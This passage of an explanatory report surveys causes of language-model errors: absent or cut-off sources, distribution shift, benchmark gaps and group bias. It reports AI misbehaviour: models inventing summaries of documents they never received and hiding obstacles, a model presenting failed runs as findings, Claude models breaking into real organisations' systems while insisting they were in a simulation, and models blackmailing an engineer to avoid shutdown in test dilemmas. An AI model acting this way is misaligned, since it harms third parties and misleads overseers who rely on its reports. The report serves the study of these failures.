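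In a separate project, the charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the results as mixed. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive questions, such as those on voter ID and asylum support. But several presented old figures or policies as current, or one UK nation's rule as UK-wide. A system can make that last mistake even with an official, up-to-date page in its prompt, for example if the page covers only England and the user lives in Scotland.

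Good evidence improves models' fact-checking much more than web search alone. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on about 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. The score, macro F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives each verdict, from true to false, equal weight. Without any sources, the models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning added only 0.06, and built-in web search didn't make them reliable, but a curated set of evidence made a large difference. That evidence consisted of PolitiFact's own summaries, which more or less gave the models the answers. The test shows that models can use the right document, but the curated set spared them the harder task of finding it.

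### Answers about material that never arrived

Sometimes the prompt contains no source, and the model answers as if it did. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay that Pascal Hetzscholdt published in October 2026 and credits to Claude, lists the usual reasons: the upload fails, the PDF is a scan with no readable text, the link leads to a login page, or the software cuts the file at a length limit. If no error message reaches the model, it can still produce a typical summary from the file name and the user's question.

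The essay's main statistic, 86.7%, comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025). OpenAI deleted every image from CharXiv, a test about charts in scientific papers, and kept the questions. Its o3 model gave confident answers about the missing charts in 86.7% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The o3 figure describes one older model's behaviour with missing charts, in a test designed to provoke the error, so it doesn't measure how often today's assistants invent summaries of lost documents. In a large sample of conversations representative of ordinary use, OpenAI put the rate of deceptive answers of all kinds at 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning.

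OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains what changed. During training, the company gave the model tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, an image was missing or a coding job was impossible, and rewarded it for admitting this. The first three rows of the results table give rates of deceptive answers. The last row gives the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer, so a higher number is better there.

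| Test | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about removed images | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing tools that don't work | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Unanswerable questions declined (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

GPT-5 improves hugely on o3 in tests that closely resemble its new training tasks, but only slightly on AbstentionBench, a broader collection from outside researchers. There it still answered nearly half of the questions it should have declined. The training seems to have taught the model to recognise particular kinds of missing input more than to detect in general when it lacks what it needs. This isn't a controlled comparison, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

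These errors have two root causes in the sense used here. Restoring the missing image would remove the error, and rewarding the model for admitting that the image is missing would mostly remove it too. A developer can't prevent every failed upload, so the reward matters even though the error began with one.

Progress since then hasn't been steady. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under "Blocker Deception". Such an omission is less blatant than describing a chart that isn't there, but the user may find it harder to spot because the rest of the work can be good.

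Cut-off documents are probably harder for a model to detect than absent ones. If the visa page stops before the paragraph about the customer's passport, the rest still looks like a complete page. The software has a record of the original's length, so it can alert the model or the user that, for example, only three of five pages got through. Hetzscholdt's essay recommends such receipts, which don't rely on the model to report accurately what it received.

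### What remains when the right source is present

Hu and colleagues ran the cleanest test of how much a good source helps a model. They paired scientists with similar careers and wrote a description that fitted both, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. In a simple example, the model must decide whether a physicist who taught at a university and did not formulate special relativity was Einstein or Fermi. In one version, the model got only the two names. In the other, it also got a factual profile of each scientist. The test had 2,925 questions, and the models had no web access.

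They also asked each model directly about the decisive fact, once for each scientist. The last column shows how many errors in the names-only version came from models that had answered both direct questions correctly.

| Model and setting | Wrong, names only | Wrong, with profiles | Errors despite knowing both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 0.2% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 0% | 36% |
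| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low reasoning | 2.5% | 0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high reasoning | 3.1% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 0% | 53% |

Across all eight rows, the profiles cut the number of errors from 3,088 to 104, a reduction of 97%. By the definition of a root cause, the missing profile caused nearly all of them. Yet in six of the eight settings, more than half of the errors concerned facts that the model could recall when asked directly. A source in the prompt therefore does more than fill gaps in memory. It also puts a fact the model already has where the model will use it. (Gemini helped to write the questions, so its low error rates may flatter it.)

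Hu and colleagues think that frequent associations from training crowd out the evidence in the prompt. Their theory can be put in terms of odds:

odds of the shortcut answer = (frequency of the shortcut association / frequency of the right one) × (how far the prompt favours the shortcut)

Suppose training made the shortcut nine times as common as the right association. If the decisive fact in the prompt favours the right answer by only 3 to 1, the combined odds are 3 to 1 for the shortcut, and the model gives the shortcut answer 75% of the time. If the fact favours the right answer by 30 to 1, the model gives the right answer about 77% of the time. The paper's main theorem covers the extreme case in which the prompt favours neither answer, so frequency alone decides. That assumption makes the proof easy, but it takes for granted what most needs explaining, which is why a model gives so little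 weight to a plain statement in the prompt. The researchers say they made the assumption to keep the mathematics manageable, and that strong enough evidence can reverse the outcome.

Hu and colleagues also checked the effect of fame, and in all eight settings models failed less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. If frequency alone drove the errors, they should have failed more often. The researchers suggest that the shortcut lies in specific links, such as between a person and a prize, rather than in how often a name appears. This may be right, but nobody outside the companies can count such links in the training text, so the role of frequency remains a hypothesis.

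Models can make errors even when they have the evidence they need. Each of the 500 everyday questions included the decisive condition, yet the four models chose wrongly in 3.6% to 36.4% of cases, and at least one model failed on 42% of the questions. In one question, payroll only scans receipts, the toll agency needs the original for a refund, and the user asks what to give payroll. A model answered "the original". An extra document would not have helped, because the question already contained all the information needed. These are trick questions, so the error rates don't carry over to ordinary requests.

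The share of errors that a source can remove depends on what the question requires. If the answer is a fact stated in a short, correct profile in the prompt, almost no errors remain. If the model has to work out what a stated condition implies, many errors can remain, and a better model helps more than a better document. The legal tools fall between these extremes. They still got many questions wrong with access to a database, partly because real collections contain overruled cases, overlapping rules and pages that apply to someone else.

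The airline should first try putting the official page into the prompt, then measure the errors that remain, including those where the assistant ignores the page. Asking the same question again won't reliably reveal those cases. Hu and colleagues tested several automatic detectors on answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so chance would score 0.5. Semantic entropy, the method from Farquhar and colleagues that looks for disagreement among repeated answers, scored 0.53 because the model was often confidently wrong. A checker that compared both candidates with their full profiles scored 0.99.

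## What goes wrong when use differs from training?

Before an airline launches a travel assistant, its staff will probably test it on questions they wrote themselves. Customers then ask about other destinations, forget to mention their nationality, or ask about a rule that changed last week. These are all examples of distribution shift. *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues, 2024) describes another, in which a film recommender trained on adults' tastes may suggest unsuitable films to children.

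### What can shift

Let x stand for a request and y for the right answer to it. Testing draws pairs of x and y from one distribution, P, and use draws them from another, Q. The model's average error in each setting is

error in testing = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)]

error in use = E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)]

where f(x) is the model's answer, E is the average over the distribution, and ℓ is the penalty, say 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Each distribution splits into two parts:

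P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how often people make each request, and P(y | x) gives the right answer to it.

If only P(x) changes, the model receives a different mix of requests. Suppose the assistant is right on 95% of common requests and 60% of rare ones. If a tenth of the test questions are rare, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. If half of the customers' requests are rare, its accuracy is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%. The error rate rises from 8.5% to 22.5%, although the model and the difficulty of each request are unchanged.

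The airline could have predicted the drop by measuring accuracy on common and rare requests separately and estimating how many customers would have rare ones. But even with a more representative test, customers with rare requests would still get a wrong answer 40% of the time. A mismatch between training and use, such as training text with few requests of that kind, could explain that error rate, but a mismatch between testing and use can't.

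The right answers can also change while the requests stay the same, which is a shift in P(y | x). If 5% of visa rules change each year, a model that had learned every rule would have about 90% of them right after two years (0.95²). Including an up-to-date document in the prompt can correct the resulting errors.

Changes in how people behave are harder to put into the formula. A test question usually contains everything needed to answer it, while a customer with the same problem may leave out a crucial detail. The customer also has to understand the reply and act on it, which the formula omits because ℓ scores only the model's answer.

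### Equal on the test, unequal in use

Suppose a second model is right on 93% of common requests and 78% of rare ones. When a tenth of the requests are rare, it scores 91.5%, the same as the first model, so the airline's test can't distinguish the two. When half are rare, it scores 85.5%, eight points more than the first.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that such ties are widespread in machine learning. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. Something as arbitrary as the random seed can affect which model it produces.

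D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A disease with β = 0.5 and D = 4 and one with β = 0.35 and D = 10 both grow at 0.25 a day, so they fit early case counts equally well. But in the standard equations the paper uses, about 15% of the population would be infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 36% at the peak of the second. They also show a pair of forecasts whose peaks are orders of magnitude apart.

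They found the same thing in real data when they built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from the genes of a mostly British group. Each predictor used a different selection from sets of closely correlated genetic variants, and all did about equally well on British test data. Their accuracy varied far more on people classed as non-British. A predictor's rank in one group was only weakly related to its rank in the other (correlation 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order).

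A more familiar problem is training data that lead every model to the same error. One system for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any model that does as well as possible on such images has to use the ink, so it will struggle with patients whose lesions no doctor has marked. Fixing this problem requires different data. With underspecification, some of the tied models may already work well in the new setting, but the developer lacks a test to identify them.

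The paper predates today's chatbots, and its experiments used models that classify or predict, so it's more the origin of a useful idea than evidence about current assistants.

### Patients instead of exam questions

The best evidence on how users change the result comes from a randomised experiment on medical advice, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. They were randomly assigned either to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a web search or their own knowledge.

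The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming a condition.

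Bean and colleagues then checked whether the model had mentioned a relevant condition at any point in the conversation.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The average fell from about 95% with the full scenario to about 69% in the conversation, and then to under 35% in the participants' own answers. More than half of the loss came after the model had said something useful. This is less surprising given that the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only about a third of the suggestions were right. The participants were hardly better than the models at telling which suggestions were right.

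Part of the earlier loss came from missing information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message gave only some of the relevant facts. In seven of those 16, the participant later mentioned more symptoms, which a doctor would have asked about. Wording also mattered. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

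The drop from 95% to 69% is only a rough measure of the effect of missing information, because the questions also differed. In the direct test, the researchers asked the models for a list of conditions, while participants asked whatever they liked. A cleaner comparison would change only how complete the description was.

Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for real users, would not have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions where the people using them scored below 20%. When language models played the patients, they named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and did poorly on different scenarios than people did. Their results were also far too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

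The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are old, and the participants were only imagining an illness. Newer models would surely do better when tested alone, but Bean and colleagues say it's unclear whether people using them would also do better. A stronger model can't by itself fix a loss of accuracy that happens after it has given the right answer.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

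Conversations create a further mismatch, because most tests put the entire task in one message. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one turn at a time. Across six kinds of task and more than 200,000 conversations, models performed 39% worse on average than when they got the whole instruction at once. They did nearly as well as with the original instruction when all the pieces arrived in a single message, so the drop came mostly from spreading the pieces over several turns.

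The models' best attempts got only slightly worse, but their results became much less reliable. They tended to guess missing details early, commit to an answer, and keep it when later messages contradicted the guess. Similarly, in two of the 30 conversations in the medical experiment, the model made a correct suggestion first, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail.

The 39% figure is a poor guide to what a customer would experience today, because the models were from early 2025 and the users were simulated, which the medical experiment gives reason to distrust. The comparison between one message and several is more useful because it suggests a fix the airline could try without changing the model. Its software could collect the customer's nationality, destination and dates, then send them to the model in a single new request.

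### Benchmarks and paid work

Companies choose models largely by their benchmark scores, so it matters whether those scores predict performance at work. The research group Epoch AI tested this on its own jobs. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standard they apply to each other's work. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

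They warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, since the requirements a model meets may be the easy ones. In one task GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. An employer would have sent every one of the tasks back. (Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably at the first attempt.)

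The November round compared newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher. In October, GPT-6 Astra had ranked above Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two tied on the work tasks.

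This resembles underspecification but isn't strictly a case of it, because the two models come from different companies and were trained differently. Distribution shift is also only part of the explanation. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks overstate models' abilities. Developers sometimes train towards the benchmark, and test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, both of which make the test differ from real use. But many benchmarks also compare models with earlier models instead of with people, so a high score on them doesn't mean a model is as good as an employee.

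Results from a larger collection of paid work suggest that the gap is closing, though agents started from a very low success rate. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a client would accept each result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably when the test came out, and Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%. The later agents also had better software around the model, so the improvement didn't come from the models alone.

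### Told it was a simulation

In most of the shifts so far, a user lost time or money or got a wrong answer. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which a shift affected outsiders. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the outside firm that built the exercises had misconfigured them, and the models were connected to the internet. The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

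The models responded differently to evidence that their environment was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was on a complete replica. It stopped when it later realised its mistake, though reruns suggest this was partly luck. Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that everything was simulated despite plenty of evidence that it wasn't.

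One possible reason is that many of the exercises in which Anthropic's models learn are simulations, so a model may lean towards assuming a simulation whenever it's unsure. If, hypothetically, 999 of every 1,000 training situations were simulated, evidence 100 times more likely in the real world than in a simulation would still leave the odds at about 10 to 1 in favour of a simulation. In training, that conclusion would usually be right. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the ground that a website was fake, and the website was indeed fake.

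If a mistaken belief fully explained the behaviour, correcting the belief should have stopped it. Anthropic's researchers tested this by editing the evidence in the transcripts and rerunning the models from that point. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue. Clearer signs that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more willing to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

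Another experiment is also evidence that the training habit is not the full explanation. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of output from the incident, without the history, the copies were much more likely to take the output as a sign of a real system. They had been through the same training, so something in the history must have affected how the model interpreted the output. It could have been the statement that there was no internet access or the many hours already spent pursuing the goal, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

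In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures caused by a sincere mistake. It now attributes them to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning, in which the models read evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no single root cause for the bias, but it believes the incidents would not have happened on a properly isolated network, which makes the misconfiguration a root cause as well.

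Anthropic's tests before release missed the problem because none combined mixed signals about reality with an exercise that had no permitted solution. The company had earlier trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and one without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation between training runs, but staff found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. D'Amour and colleagues' warning about near-ties on a test fits this decision well, although the two versions differed in more than a random seed.

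In a reconstruction of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after stating that the situation was simulated, which was true this time. The 30% is hard to interpret because nobody can safely test what these models would do in a real situation.

### Which training carries over

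Developers can't train a model on every situation it will encounter, so they depend on lessons from one setting carrying over to others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which those lessons hadn't carried over. In an earlier set of fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models acting as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had been ordinary chat without tools.

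The researchers conclude that this gap was largely responsible. When they added descriptions of tools to the chat exercises, misbehaviour in the dilemmas fell substantially, even though the tools were useless for the requests. Misbehaviour was also more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Neither the tool descriptions nor the name affects which action is right, so the models' good behaviour must have depended partly on superficial features of the setting.

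The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests after Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI in similar dilemmas behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, and it explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same with explanations, more examples | 85 million | 1% |
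| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right behaviour, in situations much like the test, barely helped until the examples included reasons. In the advice conversations, the person had the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. These conversations looked nothing like the test, but they worked as well as 28 times as much text closer to it. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave).

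The advice data also did best on a separate, broader audit of behaviour. Training on imitations of the test had lowered the test score without improving the audit results, which misleads a developer who relies on that test to detect trouble. Non-conversational text also helped. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

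These results come from 2025 models and describe the successes of a long search for data that works. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since some training carries over remarkably well and some doesn't, but developers mostly find out which by trying it.

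### Can the claim be checked?

A sceptic might object that distribution shift explains nothing when a model was trained on much of the internet. Almost any request resembles something in the training text, yet after a failure one can nearly always find some way the request differed from it. Companies rarely publish their training text, so outsiders usually can't check how unfamiliar a request was.

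Training on a huge amount of text does not rule out a distribution shift. The internet is full of medical articles, but it probably contains few conversations in which a worried person tells an assistant only half of the symptoms. Post-training is also far narrower than pretraining, and Claude 4's post-training had a large gap despite everything the model had already read. But the sceptic is right that labelling a failure "distribution shift" afterwards explains nothing. Anyone who blames a shift should name it before the failure and say what evidence would count against the claim.

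| Suspected shift | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A different mix of requests | Accuracy on each kind of request in the test, and the share of each kind in use | Accuracy in use is well below what the new mix predicts |
| Facts that changed | Accuracy on facts that changed after training ended, and on similar facts that stayed the same | Both are equally accurate |
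| An unfamiliar form | The same task in two forms, such as one message and several | Both forms fail equally often |
| Cases missing from training | The effect of adding such cases to the training, compared with adding as much other text | The other text helps just as much |

In the airline example, the new mix alone should lower accuracy by 14 points, from 91.5% to 77.5%. If accuracy in the logs is 70%, something else caused the other 7.5 points of the drop. Some errors, such as the invented birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' theory, occur without any shift.

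The last row of the table is the hardest to apply, as *Teaching Claude Why* shows. Adding cases that closely resembled the test reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, while adding a tenth as much text about other people's dilemmas reduced it to about 1%. This seems to count against the idea that missing cases were the problem, though Kutasov and colleagues would answer that the model lacked an understanding of why some actions are wrong. They may well be right, but then the similarity between texts doesn't show how far a situation is from training, and nobody yet has a better measure that works in advance.

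## Where do biased outputs about groups of people come from?

Group bias means unjustified differences in how outputs describe or treat groups of people, and it is often visible only across many outputs. A chatbot's story about a male pilot isn't an error, because many pilots are men, but if 1,000 stories about pilots contain no women, the chatbot is making a systematic error. Researchers measure group bias by counting who appears when a request doesn't specify the person's group, or by changing only the group in a request and checking whether the answer changes.

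### Choosing the likeliest word

Suppose 70% of the training examples about flight attendants show a woman, and a model has learned this share exactly. If the software samples at temperature 1, about 70% of the flight attendants in its stories will be women. If it always takes the likeliest word, all of them will be. For a choice between two options, where the majority option has probability p, its share at temperature T is

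p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

This gives 77% at a temperature of 0.7 and 84% at 0.5, so more randomness reduces this error. Unlike with a visa question, only the mix of answers can be right or wrong here, and always choosing the most likely answer leaves no mix. *SPAGBias* (2026), a test of which gender models associate with particular places, reports that a small DeepSeek model gave "man" and "woman" nearly equal probabilities and that low temperatures widened the gap.

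In other tests the temperature matters less. If a model gives one gender nearly all the probability, sampling faithfully from it will hardly ever produce the other. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) analysed over 1.5 million invented workers from four models. For DeepSeek and Mistral, every worker in the typical occupation had the same gender.

The way software selects words can also create a skew that the model doesn't have. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion language models, which start with a page of blanks and fill them in over several steps. At each step, the default software for one such model, LLaDA, draws a word for every blank, keeps the words with the highest probabilities and discards the rest. If it draws "she" where "he" is more likely, it will probably discard "she" and draw again later. An effect of the size measured in the study would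 reduce an option's chance of being chosen from 40% to 22%.

LLaDA gave a 66% probability to a story's manager being a woman, but the default software made the manager a woman in only 21% of the stories. Discarding unlikely words can't explain this reversal, since a woman was the likelier option. The software also fills in the blanks it is most confident about first, which tended to produce text that suggested a man before any pronoun appeared. Raising the temperature barely helped. When the researchers had the software choose the pronoun first, they could get within 1.4 percentage points of an even split. The model stayed the same, so the software's selection method is a root cause of this error.

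Most chatbots don't use diffusion, and for them sampling at temperature 1 follows the model's probabilities exactly. When Che and colleagues switched an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B, from sampling to the likeliest word, the share of women rose only from 78.6% to 81.7%. (An average like this can hide larger shifts in opposite directions for different occupations.)

### From the training text to the finished model

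The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo models, so outsiders can trace a skew in the models' outputs back to that text. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) counted gendered words near the names of 220 occupations in a sample of the text. They then generated over three million responses about the same occupations. The table converts their bias score into the average share of whichever gender was more common in each occupation.

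| Stage | Average share of the more common gender |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 75% |
| Model after pretraining | 85% |
| After training on example answers | 71% |
| After further training on preferred answers | 75% |

Only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned female in the text, and the pretrained model exaggerated the imbalance. The sampling settings and the type of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variation in the share of women, so sampling was not the main reason. The imbalance in the last row is similar in size to that in the original text but in the opposite direction, because the final model over-represented women in most occupations. The comparison is imperfect because the pretrained model completed sentences while the others answered questions.

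Image generators can seem to exaggerate the biases in their training data partly because of a distribution shift between training captions and prompts. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* that Stable Diffusion seemed to exaggerate the gender imbalances in its training pictures considerably. But the training captions often stated a person's gender, and their prompts didn't. If captions say "female mechanic" for women and just "mechanic" for men, the prompt "mechanic" resembles the captions of pictures of men. The exaggeration shrank drastically once they allowed for such differences.

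In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, at four points in its training, for stories about workers in 15 occupations. The prompts didn't mention gender. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences, and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The uncertainty ranges for these figures overlap heavily, so the later increases may be noise.

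The stereotypes remained after this shift. For example, if a pretrained model portrays half of artists and 2% of carpenters as women, multiplying the odds by 3.14 raises the share to 76% for artists but only 6% for carpenters. The cause of the shift is unclear. Words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men in the example answers, and most mentions of the 15 occupations in those answers were associated with men.

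Commercial models show similar shifts. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), ten models typically made 65% to more than 80% of their characters women. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, all four models made most chefs women, although women are 23% of chefs in US labour statistics. In animal stories, however, male characters far outnumber female ones. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) reports that models gave most animal characters no clear gender, but made 40.6% male and only 2.2% female. The paper suggests that developers may encourage neutral characters to counteract bias. If so, this effort has left very few female characters in these stories.

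### Why answers become more alike

Post-training can also narrow a model's range of answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that was asked five times for a joke about coffee and told the same one each time. The paper attributes much of this narrowing to the people whose ratings guide post-training, because they tend to prefer familiar text.

To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and used a pretrained model's probabilities to measure how typical each answer was. Raters found the more typical answers more helpful. The strength of this preference, α, was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pretrained model supplied the probabilities. In their theory, post-training then produces

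new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × exp(quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where β controls how closely training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Among equally good answers the quality term cancels out, and the rest has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. If α equals β, γ is 2, and a 70% majority becomes 84%, as it would at a temperature of 0.5. But this change is inside the model, so a user who sets the temperature to 1 doesn't undo it.

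The ratings are better evidence for the direction of this effect than for its size, because the researchers estimated α from probabilities per token, while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer. The theory also can't account for everything post-training does to group bias. It predicts that a majority will grow, but OLMo 3 wrote more women even in occupations that its example answers associated mainly with men.

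Asking for several answers at once restores some variety. *Verbalized Sampling* reports 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing when the prompt asks for, say, five answers with their probabilities. The probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for all the answers worked about as well.

Raising the temperature has mixed effects on the variety of simulated survey answers. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), higher temperatures made the answers much more varied but produced more invalid ones. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of one model's answers and left their overall spread almost the same. Extra training on survey data had probably made that model very unlikely to give other answers. This loss of variety isn't inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning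 Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give answers that are too varied.

Using several companies' models may not restore variety either. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, at temperature 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8, where unrelated texts score between 0.1 and 0.2. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

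Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated texts are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic even if their ideas differ, and 20% to 32% of such pairs also scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. Nobody collected human answers to the same requests, so it's unknown whether people would vary more. Time was also one of the least varied of 12 topics. Still, 80.5% of 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models involved a river, which is hard to attribute to the measurement method. For group bias, the worry is that if different companies' models converge in the same way, they will leave out the same people.

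### Changing only the person

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models judge people by how they write. It compared models' responses to texts in African American English and standard American English, without stating anyone's race. The models suggested less prestigious jobs for the speakers of African American English and were more likely to convict them of crimes. The models were older, but the method remains important because training may have reduced a model's bias in response to the word "Black" without removing its bias against a dialect.

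*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social background. Across more than 1.7 million outputs, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. Clinical guidelines didn't justify these differences. The models more often directed some groups, including Black and homeless patients, to urgent care or invasive procedures, so unequal treatment can mean too much care as well as too little.

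Hiring tests show most clearly how bias has changed over time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved the White names 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in a field experiment with large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured the Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear difference. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear difference by race or gender. All of these tests used temperature zero, so random sampling can't explain the gaps.

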